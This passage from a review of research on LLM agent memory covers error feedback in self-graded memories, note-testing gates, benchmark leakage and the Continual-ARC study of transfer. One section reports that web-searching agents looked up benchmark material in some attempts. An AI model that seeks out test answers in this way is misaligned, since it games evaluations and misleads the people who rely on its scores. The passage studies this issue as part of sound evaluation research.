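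Asadolahi and colleagues model how this feeds back. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and let the agent's error rate be $e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$, where $e_0$ is its error rate with a clean memory and $\kappa$ measures how strongly bad memories affect it. If the agent approves wrong answers with probability $\ell$ and right answers with probability $s$, the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

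$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s}.$$

The share of trusted memories that are wrong settles where $q(p) = p$. On a database task, $\kappa$ was estimated at about 0.38. Suppose the agent also has a 40% error rate with a clean memory, and approves 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If bad memories had no effect on its work, 23% of its trusted memories would be wrong. With that effect included, the share settles at about 33%, and the agent's error rate rises from 40% to about 53%. In this example the memory gets worse and then stabilises. It would collapse only if bad memories had a much stronger effect.

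Regrading the answers with a better model, GPT-5.4, did little to fix Haiku's memory. It raised the correlation between stored grades and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Different models can make the same mistakes. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all gave the same verdict, it was right only 21% of the time.

Looking up a fact is close to having the answer key, and many tasks don't have one. The researchers therefore also tried LUCID, which lowers the grades of suspicious memories without using the correct answers. They tested it on BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by writing database queries. The agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with a memory it graded itself, and 56.9% with LUCID. Even the self-graded memory helped slightly, so the Echo Gap made it less useful but not harmful.

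A method like LUCID can also lower the grades of good memories by mistake. If $g$ is the benefit of demoting a wrong memory and $h$ the cost of demoting a good one, demotion helps on average only if the share of flagged memories that are really wrong is greater than

$$\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If losing a good memory does three times as much harm as removing a bad one does good, deleting flagged memories helps overall only when more than 75% of the flags are right. On BIRD, 90% of the flags were right.

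### Testing a note before keeping it

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough gate so far, which treats each note as a hypothesis. The model must state when the note applies, what to do, what should happen and how to check it. The system then attempts 40 test tasks with and without the note: eight on which the note should help, 16 designed to show whether it is too broad, and 16 that the agent can already do. If a useful note fails only in certain situations, the system can narrow the note's conditions once and test it again.

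This gate kept 104 of 380 proposed notes. Another 101 improved performance on the tasks they were meant for but failed the other checks, so a gate that tested only for improvement would have kept them too.

Tang and colleagues measured the benefit of the tests by replacing them with a language model's judgement. Success fell from 39.8% to 36.7% on WebArena, and average task completion fell from 78.8% to 74.1% on AppWorld. When they instead removed only the tests for overly broad notes, the share of kept notes that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

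This testing takes a lot of computation. Running forty tasks with and without a note takes 80 runs, and the system can propose three notes after each task, which makes 240 runs. At 80 runs per note, testing 380 notes to keep 104 takes about 290 runs per note kept, unless the system can reuse some results. An agent without memory might also improve if it could use that much computation on its tasks. The method also needs an automatic check for success, which benchmarks provide but much ordinary work lacks.

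Even with 40 tasks, luck can decide whether a note is accepted. The default settings require an average gain of at least 3 points on the eight tasks that the note should improve. If each task is scored as pass or fail, one lucky success is enough. The other checks are so strict that one new failure can get a note rejected. If an agent repeats an earlier success 95% of the time and runs each task once, a note that had no effect would pass the check on the 16 familiar tasks less than half the time. Repeating the runs would reduce both problems but raise the cost further.

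Tests of a memory that use less compute also check less. Yin and colleagues' system, Anchor, has the model repeat one past decision with and without a note. This takes only a few model calls, but it can't show whether the note will mislead the agent elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each new skill before storing it, which raised WebShop success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules and summaries. But skills that pass this review can apparently still do harm, since adding them to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

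People can also review notes before they become permanent rules. *Magnolia* (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry agent whose notes can become permanent rules only after they appear in at least three sessions, pass a panel of language-model checks and receive a researcher's approval. Over 317 tracked runs, the agent accumulated 116 project notes, which yielded four rules. The main drawback is that the process takes researchers' time. Appearing in three sessions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that has read a note may act on it and then report the same lesson again.

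The agent couldn't catch some of its errors from its own results alone. After 25 molecules went through a calculation without trouble, it recorded that a preparatory step was unnecessary for flat, rigid molecules, but withdrew the claim after an audit of the code behind a published database. In another project, it tested how well small protein fragments would bind to a larger protein. Changing the binding site improved the scores and looked like a solution, but the researchers' collaborators then pointed to a revised paper showing that the new site was wrong.

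## How do test answers leak into an agent's memory?

A memory can raise an agent's test score without any transfer if it contains information about the test. That information can be solutions to the test tasks or experience from nearly identical tasks. Researchers can also introduce it by trying several memories on the test and reporting the best. Some of these effects are large. Agent Workflow Memory reports a gain of 20.5 percentage points, which fell to 12.7 after near-duplicate tasks were removed from the test.

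### Solutions to the test tasks

Agents that build machine-learning models are especially exposed to leakage. Researchers often test them on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Winning teams often publish their methods, so a memory built from these write-ups can contain the solution to the competition used to test the agent.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that excluding the test competition by name isn't enough to prevent leaks. Kaggle has hosted several rounds of a contest called the AI Mathematical Olympiad. The second round builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal programs reuses code from the first round's winner. An agent tested on the first round could therefore get part of the winning solution from notes about the second.

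The benchmark MLE-InsightBench has 160 competitions in 12 groups. One competition from each group serves as a test task, and the other 148 are sources of advice. A source can't be a competition that the test task could have influenced, so later editions of a test competition are excluded. Earlier editions are allowed, because a person entering this year's contest could study last year's.

The rule is based on influence rather than dates, so the agent can learn from an unrelated competition even if it took place after the test task. A strict date rule would be simpler but would leave fewer competitions to learn from. But ruling out influence is harder than checking dates, because a winning method can spread among competitors without anyone recording where it came from.

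A model turned the winning solutions to the source competitions into advice. During this step, a filter blocked 1,985 URL patterns connected with the test tasks. The tested agent had no web search.

The gains were large even with these precautions. Jin and colleagues ran each of the 12 test tasks six times and scaled the results so that each task's worst run scored 0 and its best scored 1. The average rose from 0.302 without advice to 0.676 with advice in skill folders. Scores rose on all 12 tasks, significantly on 11. The reported improvement of 123.9% depends on this scale, though, and the changes in raw scores vary widely. On an image-matching task the score rose from 21.1 to 35.2, while on another the average error fell only from 0.0255 to 0.0249.

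In one task, the agent had to forecast electricity use and production for Estonian customers with solar panels, but the latest customer data always arrived two days late. Without advice, the agent wrote a program that relied on data it wouldn't have in time, and its average error was 228. With advice, it allowed for the delay, and its average error fell to 65. The advice came from competitions about COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, so this looks like real transfer between subjects.

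The experience came from human experts, so the result doesn't show that agents can learn as much from their own work. The model may also have seen solutions to the test tasks in its training data. Jin and colleagues note that this would affect the agent with and without advice, but perhaps not equally, because advice about a winning approach could help the model recall a solution it had seen.

The study did not run the same agent with a leaky memory, so it doesn't measure how much leakage would have inflated the scores. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in agents that search the web. Five agents looked for benchmark material online in 2.1% to 11.2% of their attempts, and blocking that material lowered their overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points. An agent with a memory could also save what it found and reuse it. EvoSkill's advice to search more widely may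 carry a similar risk, since an agent that visits more pages is more likely to come across the benchmark's answers.

MLE-bench, an older benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, has paused new submissions to its leaderboard, partly because of concerns like these.

### Learning during the test

Many memory systems learn from the test tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes ACE, which keeps a growing list of advice. In ACE's online mode, the agent answers a test question with the current list, and the system then uses that question to update the list. Agent Workflow Memory's online mode works similarly.

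An agent that answers each question before storing anything from it in memory is doing legitimate online learning. Jin and colleagues don't count this as leakage in itself, but they warn that the order of tasks can create leakage, for example if an agent works on the second round of a contest before the first.

When an agent is scored online, almost every test task helps build the memory it uses on later tasks, so the score doesn't come from a held-out test. The score also averages over the whole run, as the memory grows from empty to full, so it doesn't show how well the finished memory would work on new tasks. Freezing the memory and testing it on tasks from outside the sequence would show that. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) tests memories both when frozen and while they are still being updated.

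Feedback after each task can also reveal information about the correct answer. Ye and colleagues gave their agents a true pass-or-fail score, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have unless someone checked its work. Agents can also improve without correct answers. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score by up to 17.1 points using only what the agent could see when it ran its code.

Detailed feedback can reveal the answer, as happened when Ye and colleagues added the grading criteria to the feedback. One task asked for the two best-selling products of 2022. The agent got one right, and the criteria named the other, the "Sprite Stasis Ball 65 cm". If the model put that name in a note, the agent could answer part of a later question about the three best-selling products without looking anything up. With such feedback, a higher score would be poor evidence of transfer.

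### Near-duplicate tasks

An agent can see a near-copy of a test task even if nobody gives it any answers. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks made from only 241 templates. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and its tasks differ in which sites they name. If an agent works through the whole benchmark in any order, 571 of the tasks (70%) come after another task from the same template.

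Tasks made from the same template can still require different steps, so a stored routine won't always work. When it does, the agent has only solved a new instance of a familiar task.

Even when test tasks are set aside at random, the memory can still contain tasks built from the same templates. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes a test on 88 WebArena tasks with a memory built from the other 724. With a random split of that size, a test task from a template with three tasks would have at least one of the other two in the memory about 99% of the time. *Mem-π* (2026) includes this overlap by design, using 20 versions of each of 33 templates in an office software benchmark for training and 10 others for testing. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder set of web tasks, has 117 templates with about 4.5 tasks each, so nearly four in five tasks repeat an earlier template.

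*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a striking example. In its system, a model revises a set of notes as it works through a test, without seeing any correct answers. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. For instance, a solution for 7, 7, 8 and 11 is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11).

GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles with a simple prompt, 19% with the system's full instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with the memory. Early in the test, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination of numbers and operations. It saved the program and used roughly the same code on later puzzles.

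The memory caused most of this gain, because the agent with an empty memory had the same instructions. The result shows that an agent can find a general method by itself, recognise its value and keep it, but not that the method helps with a different task. All 100 puzzles are the same task with different numbers, and a single program solves every one that has a solution. Telling GPT-4o to write such a program each time might have worked just as well. Suzgun and colleagues compared the memory with general instructions on using Python, but not with that specific instruction.

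Their other tests are more informative about transfer. The table compares two versions of the system that have the same instructions, one that retrieves similar past questions and one with an empty memory.

| Test | GPT-4o, empty | GPT-4o, memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, empty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 19.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Filling in missing operators | 88.0% | 99.2% | 56.4% | 97.8% |
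| Competition maths, 2020–24 | 24.1% | 24.8% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.1% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| Engineering | 51.6% | 51.2% | 57.2% | 67.6% |
| Physics | 70.8% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

In the first two tests, one program can solve every question. The questions in the other four vary much more, and GPT-4o gained almost nothing on them except in physics. Claude never found the program for the Game of 24, but it gained 6 to 11 points on the varied questions. Claude's smaller gains are therefore better evidence of transfer than GPT-4o's 99%.

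Extra computation may explain some of the gains. On one maths exam, Claude used about twice as many tokens with this memory as with an empty one. However, taking the most common of three answers, which also uses more computation, didn't raise its score on that exam.

### Choosing the memory that scores best

Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a memory on the same test and reports the highest score. Even if all ten are equally good, one will probably have been lucky. If each score has a standard error of $\sigma$ and the scores vary independently, the expected best score is about

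$$\mu + 1.54\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the true success rate. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, $\sigma$ is 5 points, so the best of the ten would look almost 8 points better than it is. No test answer has entered the memory as text, but the test has helped to choose what the memory contains.

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system that guards against test answers leaking into its memory. The memory is a short text that starts empty and comes to hold a strategy, skills and procedures.

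1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks.
2. The model rewrites the text in light of the results.
3. The agent uses the new text on separate validation tasks.
4. The system saves the new text as its best version only if it beats the previous best on those tasks.
5. After the last round, the agent takes the final test with the best version, on tasks that the system has not used before.

Nguyen and colleagues also chose a text by its score on the practice tasks, to see what happens without separate validation tasks. On ALFWorld, that text scored 100% in practice and 66.7% on the test, so the practice score would have overstated the agent's ability by 33 points.

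Separate validation barely improved the memory. The agent scored 67.3% on the test with the text chosen this way, 0.6 points more than with the text chosen without separate validation. It scored 63.6% with no text. The experiment is good evidence that a score used for selection can't also serve as the final result, but weak evidence that validation leads to better memories.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several systems on the same tasks. The first column of results comes from a 7-billion-parameter model and the others from a larger one. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative for a shop.

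| System | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | τ-bench success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7% | 0.136 | 36.7% |
| RSEA | 69.3% | 0.437 | 40.0% |
| ACE | 66.9% | 0.453 | 40.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65.4% | 0.460 | 51.7% |
| No memory | 64.6% | 0.429 | 41.7% |
| GEPA | 63.9% | 0.415 | 41.7% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet had the highest score on ALFWorld and by far the lowest on WebShop. Testing it on only one of these benchmarks could make it look like a success or a failure, so choosing which benchmark to publish can mislead readers in the same way as choosing which memory to publish.

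Nguyen and colleagues attribute Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse to its lack of a validation step. Agent Workflow Memory has no such step either, yet it scored highest on both τ-bench and WebShop, so other differences between the systems must matter too. The τ-bench results come from one run on 60 tasks, so Agent Workflow Memory's 10-point lead over the agent without memory is a difference of six tasks. On WebShop, RSEA rejected every text it wrote and ran with an empty one, so the difference between 0.437 and 0.429 is due to chance.

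Selection can also happen when researchers write up their results. Suzgun and colleagues tested two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet and used the better score on each test as their headline figure. Claude scored 50.0% with the first version and 46.7% with the second on a 2024 maths exam, but 61.1% with the first and 68.7% with the second on graduate-level science. Someone who had to choose one version in advance could not count on getting the better score on every test.

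Some researchers choose a memory or memory design without using the test tasks. Xiong, Hu and Clune had a model search through 43 memory designs using one set of tasks, then tested the best design on another set. *MemQ* (2026) chose the best memory using the tasks that had filled it, then ran the held-out test.

### Comparing gains by template

A reader can check whether near-duplicates explain a gain by dividing the test tasks into two groups. One group contains tasks that share a template with a task already in memory, and the other contains tasks that don't. For an agent that works through all of WebArena, the overall gain is

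$$G = 0.70\,G_{\text{shared}} + 0.30\,G_{\text{new}}.$$

An overall gain of 7 points could therefore come from a gain of 10 points on tasks with repeated templates and none on tasks with new ones. Each group of tasks needs its own comparison with the no-memory agent, because one group may be harder than the other.

Wang and colleagues came close to this check when they tested Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-4 on one randomly chosen task per template.

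| Tasks | Without workflows | With workflows | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WebArena | 15.0% | 35.5% | 20.5 |
| One task per template | 20.5% | 33.2% | 12.7 |

The drop in the gain is probably smaller than it looks. The 15.0% baseline doesn't match the same agent's scores on the five individual sites, which average about 19%. With a baseline of 19%, the gain on the full benchmark would be about 17 points rather than 20.5.

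The test with one task per template also gave the agent about a quarter as many tasks to learn from, which may have reduced the gain. Keeping the full stream and scoring the first task from each template separately would avoid this problem.

The remaining 12.7 points are evidence of transfer between different tasks on the same website, although they amount to only about 25 tasks. Newer agents may not show the same gain, since Ye and colleagues found no overall improvement from Agent Workflow Memory with a stronger model.

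A memory that helps only on shared templates can still be useful for repetitive work, but its developers can't claim that it transfers. A gain on new templates is evidence of transfer but not proof, because two templates can require almost the same steps. Continual-ARC, another benchmark, similarly tests agents separately on tasks they have seen and on held-out tasks. These splits don't show whether the memory contains published solutions or whether the developers chose it by its test score, so readers also need to know where its contents came from and which tasks the developers used to select it.

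## How can remembering old tasks be told apart from improving at new ones?

An agent that stores a program for every task it sees can seem to learn fast without getting any better at new tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a long stream of puzzles, froze what they had learned, and then tested them on fresh versions of those puzzles and on unfamiliar ones. Agents that stored a program for each puzzle cut their costs by 65% to 81% on the fresh versions, but not measurably on the unfamiliar puzzles. Training a small model's weights on a stronger model's play helped with both.

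### Puzzles that return with new inputs

The stream uses ARC puzzles, the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, in which the solver has to work out each rule from a few demonstrations. Under one rule, the output is a larger grid whose four quarters hold the input and three rotated copies of it. The puzzles need no knowledge of law, medicine or programming libraries, so an agent is less likely to improve by recalling something from its training data.

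The main stream has 25 tasks, each with its own rule, and each task appears eight times, for a total of 200 instances. A generator draws a new input every time, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. At most four tasks are active at once, and as many as 141 instances can pass before a task returns. Every instance starts a fresh conversation, so only what the agent saved carries over.

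The agent sees the input grid and a code that identifies the task. It needs the code because the same grid can belong to two tasks with different rules. It can then ask for up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight wrong answers, each of which uses 1 point. Failing uses the whole budget of 16 points. An agent that solves a puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer uses 4 points, or 25% of the budget. An agent that already has the rule in memory can solve the puzzle without using any points.

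After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests. The seen test has four fresh instances of each of the 25 tasks, and the unseen test has one instance of each of 100 other ARC tasks. The agent does not carry over what it learns on one test puzzle to another.

### The reset control

Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with a baseline they call the reset, in which the same agent attempts the same puzzles with its memory wiped before each instance.

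Comparing an agent's first visit to each task with its later visits would be less reliable. An agent that stored nothing used 3 to 16 percentage points more of its budget on later visits than on first visits, presumably because the later instances happened to be harder. An agent that was learning could therefore appear to be getting worse.

Let $U_0$ be the average share of the budget that the reset uses and $U$ the share that the learner uses. Let $U^*$ be the share that a perfect memory would use, paying the reset's cost the first time each task appears and nothing after that. The share learned during the stream is

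$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}.$$

On the two tests, the best possible cost is zero, so the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

Suppose the reset uses 60% of the budget, perfect memory would use 20%, and the learner uses 40%. The learner has saved 20 of the 40 points that perfect memory would save, so $L = 0.5$. If the reset used 60% on a test and the learner used 40%, $S$ would be 20/60, or about 0.33. Both measures are 0 if memory makes no difference and negative if it makes the learner use more of the budget than the reset.

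$S$ can be large even when the saving is tiny. Cutting an agent's use of its budget from 2% to 1% gives the same $S$ as cutting it from 80% to 40%, so interpreting $S$ also requires knowing the budgets.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

The simplest memory that Lenton and colleagues tested is a cache, which stores the demonstrations the agent has paid for and shows them again for free when the task returns. With a program library, the model also writes the rule as a Python program. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the library saves it and runs it automatically next time.

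Other agents used prime-agent, a publicly available harness in which the agent decides what to save. Some also received guidance to write, check, save and reuse one program per task. The table gives 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model and method | Share learned | Saved on seen tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, cache | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
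| Qwen3.5-9B, program library | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.64) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harness as shipped | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harness with guidance | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |
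| GLM-5.3 Flash, cache | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, program library | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, harness as shipped | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, harness with guidance | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |

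With Qwen, the program library does about as well as the trained weights on the stream and on seen tasks, but the two differ on unseen tasks. A benchmark with only repeated tasks would not have shown this difference.

One memory did help slightly with unseen tasks, but too little to show up in an ordinary run. When the team ran GLM in the unguided harness three times and gave it the unseen test 33 times in all, its notes saved 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12). On seen tasks they saved 0.25, about half of what the cache saved.

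### What three harnesses stored

Lenton and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, in prime-agent and two other harnesses. The table shows the share saved on seen tasks at high reasoning effort.

| Harness | As shipped | Asked to save anything useful | Told to save programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.82) |
| hermes-agent | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.39) | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.81) |
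| openclaw | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.03) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.82) |

The unguided harnesses failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, a note disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global. The instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, the agent loaded its skills on almost every return, but the skills mostly held general advice on solving puzzles, which didn't lower its costs.

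In openclaw, a note enters permanent memory only after the agent's searches have found it several times, and no note met this condition. When the researchers asked the agent to save useful information, it wrote 47 to 84 notes per run. But in the 329 returns with surviving logs, it opened a note named after the current task only once.

The set-up may have contributed to two of these failures. Prime-agent's tool for reviewing its notes didn't load, and openclaw's memory search couldn't reach a service it needed. Fixing these problems made no clear difference in the checks the researchers ran, although they repeated the prime-agent runs only with Qwen and GLM.

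GLM had a similar problem finding its notes. It wrote a rule in words for every task, but prime-agent listed only six notes at the start of an instance, before the agent knew which task it faced. GLM had the right note for 154 of its returns to a task, but the note was on the list in only 40 of them. It spent 10.6% of its budget on those 40 returns and 23.7% on the others.

Telling the agents what to store and where to look mostly fixed these problems on seen tasks, but not on unseen ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, no GPT-6 Luna agent with a memory saved a measurable share on the unseen test at any effort setting, and in four cases the memory made the agent worse.

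### Could any stored code have helped?

The program library unsurprisingly failed on unseen tasks, since a program that rotates a grid won't solve a puzzle about filling in shapes. But ARC tasks share smaller parts. The code that generates the 400 puzzles the stream draws from uses one set of 160 basic functions, such as filling cells and shifting objects. Storing similar functions might help an agent on new puzzles.

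Lenton and colleagues told GLM to move reusable parts of its programs into a shared file, which held 75 functions by the end of the stream. But 21 of the 25 stored programs each just called a single function that contained its whole solution, and only one function appeared in two programs. On unseen tasks, the agent's saving was −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.07).

GLM then received 131 of the real functions, covering everything the stream's rules use. The functions produced no measurable savings on unseen tasks, or even on seen ones, whose rules use those same functions. GLM called them in fewer than one in ten instances and wrote its other programs in plain Python. As with TroVE's test for prime numbers, the model could already write what the library offered.

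The scoring also leaves GLM little room to improve. With guidance and an empty memory, it solved about 96% of the unseen puzzles and used 2.60 points per puzzle, 1.86 of them on demonstrations. It needs at least one demonstration to learn a new rule, whatever its library contains.

Qwen had much more room to improve, since it solved fewer than a third of the unseen puzzles, but it may be too weak to use stored code. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is a stronger model. On harder puzzles from ARC's second edition, it solved only about 15% of the unseen tasks at first sight. Its program library saved 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) on seen tasks and −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) on unseen ones. Kimi effectively ran at low reasoning effort, so a model that reasons for longer might get more from its programs.

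### The same teacher, in notes and in weights

Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen's weights with a method called DAgger. Qwen plays the stream, and at each point GLM writes the reply it would have given in Qwen's place. Training then adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to Qwen so that its replies become more like GLM's. Qwen does not encounter the unseen tasks during training.

The trained model solved 49% of the unseen puzzles, while untrained Qwen solved 19% in the same harness. Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen gave up on about two thirds of the test puzzles, mostly after writing replies with no readable action. In a simpler set-up without the harness, untrained Qwen solved about 32% of the unseen puzzles, so training had still made the model clearly better at them. Untrained Qwen used about 73% of the budget in that set-up and the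 trained model used 60%, so against this baseline the saving would be roughly 0.17 rather than 0.29.

The trained model had a stronger teacher, while an agent that writes its own notes has none, which could make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore had GLM play the stream and write Qwen's notes and programs. With guidance for both models, Qwen saved 0.34 on seen tasks but −0.05 on unseen ones. They also put all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. Qwen then saved 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) on seen tasks, as much as the trained model did, but only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) on unseen ones.

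A stronger teacher is therefore not enough to make notes transfer. But the trained model also received far more teaching. It was trained on 21,047 replies with GLM's full reasoning, or 21.3 million tokens, which is 162 times what Qwen could read at once. The experiment doesn't show whether weights are a better place to store what GLM taught or can just hold more of it.

More varied practice also helped, but only with longer training. With two users, each bringing 25 different tasks, the trained model saved 0.40 on unseen puzzles. With four users it saved 0.39, which rose to 0.46 after the team trained it for longer on the same data.

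None of this shows that an agent can improve its weights from its own experience. The researchers tried two methods that don't imitate the teacher's replies directly, and neither learned reliably. The successful method took 263 GPU-hours, which cost about \$1,182, plus \$71 for GLM's replies.

There are other reasons for caution. The intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs. The team also tuned the method partly on 23 of the 100 unseen test tasks, although leaving those out lowers the saving only from 0.29 to 0.27. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood all work at Unify, which builds agent systems, though they didn't test a Unify product. They released their code and run records, so others can check the results, but nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced them.

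### Rules that survive when the code does not

ARC's third edition replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines the files an agent wrote as it moved through the levels. The agent could keep scripts and notes, and it had a complete log of its past moves. In each of seven runs with three models, it cleared between 34 and all 183 levels.

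The agent almost never ran an old script on a new level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level. The agent neither reused nor rewrote 74% of the scripts it had written before a level change, mostly because they contained details of the old level, such as the size of the board.

When the agent rewrote a script, it tended to keep the general rules. In one game, it kept five functions that described how the game works and replaced four that described the previous level. Counting calls to old scripts would therefore miss most of what the agent carried forward, but a comparison with a reset would not.

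Wu and colleagues ran no agent with an empty memory, so they can't say whether carrying rules forward raised the score. Lenton and colleagues made that comparison, using fresh versions of the first levels of 15 games. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.8% of the levels both with prime-agent's memory and with that memory wiped. However, prime-agent has no complete log to consult, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

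Old code also caused mistakes. In one game, a control reversed direction between levels, and all three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. Two then rewrote the script so that the agent had to supply the direction each time, and at the next reversal they found the right one within a few moves. The third only corrected the stored value and made the same mistake again when the direction changed back.

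### Office and software work

The puzzles in Continual-ARC have much less in common with each other than office tasks do. Each new puzzle has a new rule, whereas a new bug in a familiar code repository involves the same files, tests and conventions as earlier bugs. The gains on robot and workplace tasks described earlier may depend on this kind of shared environment.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with weight training in such environments. The researchers also used Qwen3.5-9B, but without a stronger teacher. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments, in five orders. Its memory was a set of its own successful attempts, which the harness copied into the prompt. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn anything from it, so any gain had to come from other tasks.

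| Environment | No learning | Past attempts in prompt | Weight training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code repository | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| File tasks in simulated apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| One financial database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

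Here the memory beat weight training in three of the four environments. One reason is that the agent no longer had to rediscover how each environment works. In the simulated apps, for example, it almost stopped looking up the documentation. The weight training also had less to learn from than in Continual-ARC, because it used only the agent's own attempts and their scores.

Some of these gains were on very similar tasks. In all 22 laboratory tasks, the agent has to find a temperature or a melting point, so a past attempt may contain most of the procedure for a new one. The bugs in the code repository are probably more varied, which makes the rise from 13.4% to 33.4% better evidence of transfer. But part of that rise came from finishing more attempts before the limit, and the study didn't test the memory on a different repository.

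The memory also led the agent to submit more and more of its answers on the database tasks without first running a query to check them. Training the model's weights as well restored much of the checking.

Memories seem to do worse when the kind of work changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. With a form of weight training in which the model learns from its own earlier version, it finished at or above its starting score on all three. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) reports a similar problem for agents that edit a shared prompt or workspace. New edits can overwrite earlier knowledge and interfere with tasks the agent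 hasn't met.

The Continual-ARC results therefore provide little evidence about whether notes on a code repository will help an agent fix the next bug there. They are more relevant to a claim that experience has made an agent better at unfamiliar work in general.

A developer can both give an agent notes and train its model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes training a model to use the experience it retrieves, and reports that this substantially improved its performance on groups of tasks it had not seen. What an agent gains from its notes may therefore depend partly on whether its model has learned to use them.

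## What test would make a claim of transfer credible?

A credible test gives an agent new tasks that differ from its past tasks in a stated way. The agent must do better with its memory than with each of four substitutes: an empty memory, extra computation, raw records of its past work, and irrelevant notes of the same length. No published experiment appears to include all of these comparisons, but a research group could run the following protocol.

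1. State the claim, including how the new tasks differ from the old ones, because evidence for a small step does not support a claim about a large one.
2. Separate test tasks from source tasks by template, task family, environment and date, so that the memory can't contain a near-copy of a test task.
3. Put every rule that the grader enforces into the task prompt, so that the memory can't raise the score just by revealing those rules.
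4. Build the memory several times, with the source tasks in different orders, because a lucky early note can affect a whole run.
5. Freeze each memory before the test, so that it can't learn from the test tasks.
6. Run the same test with an empty memory, with extra computation, with raw trajectories and with a placebo memory, because each rules out a different explanation for a gain.
7. Repeat the test with other models, because a memory that helps one may not help another.
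8. Report transfer, forgetting, harm, use and cost separately, because an average can hide all of them.
9. Fix the number of runs and the analysis in advance, because stopping at a good result exaggerates the gain.

### Choosing the test tasks

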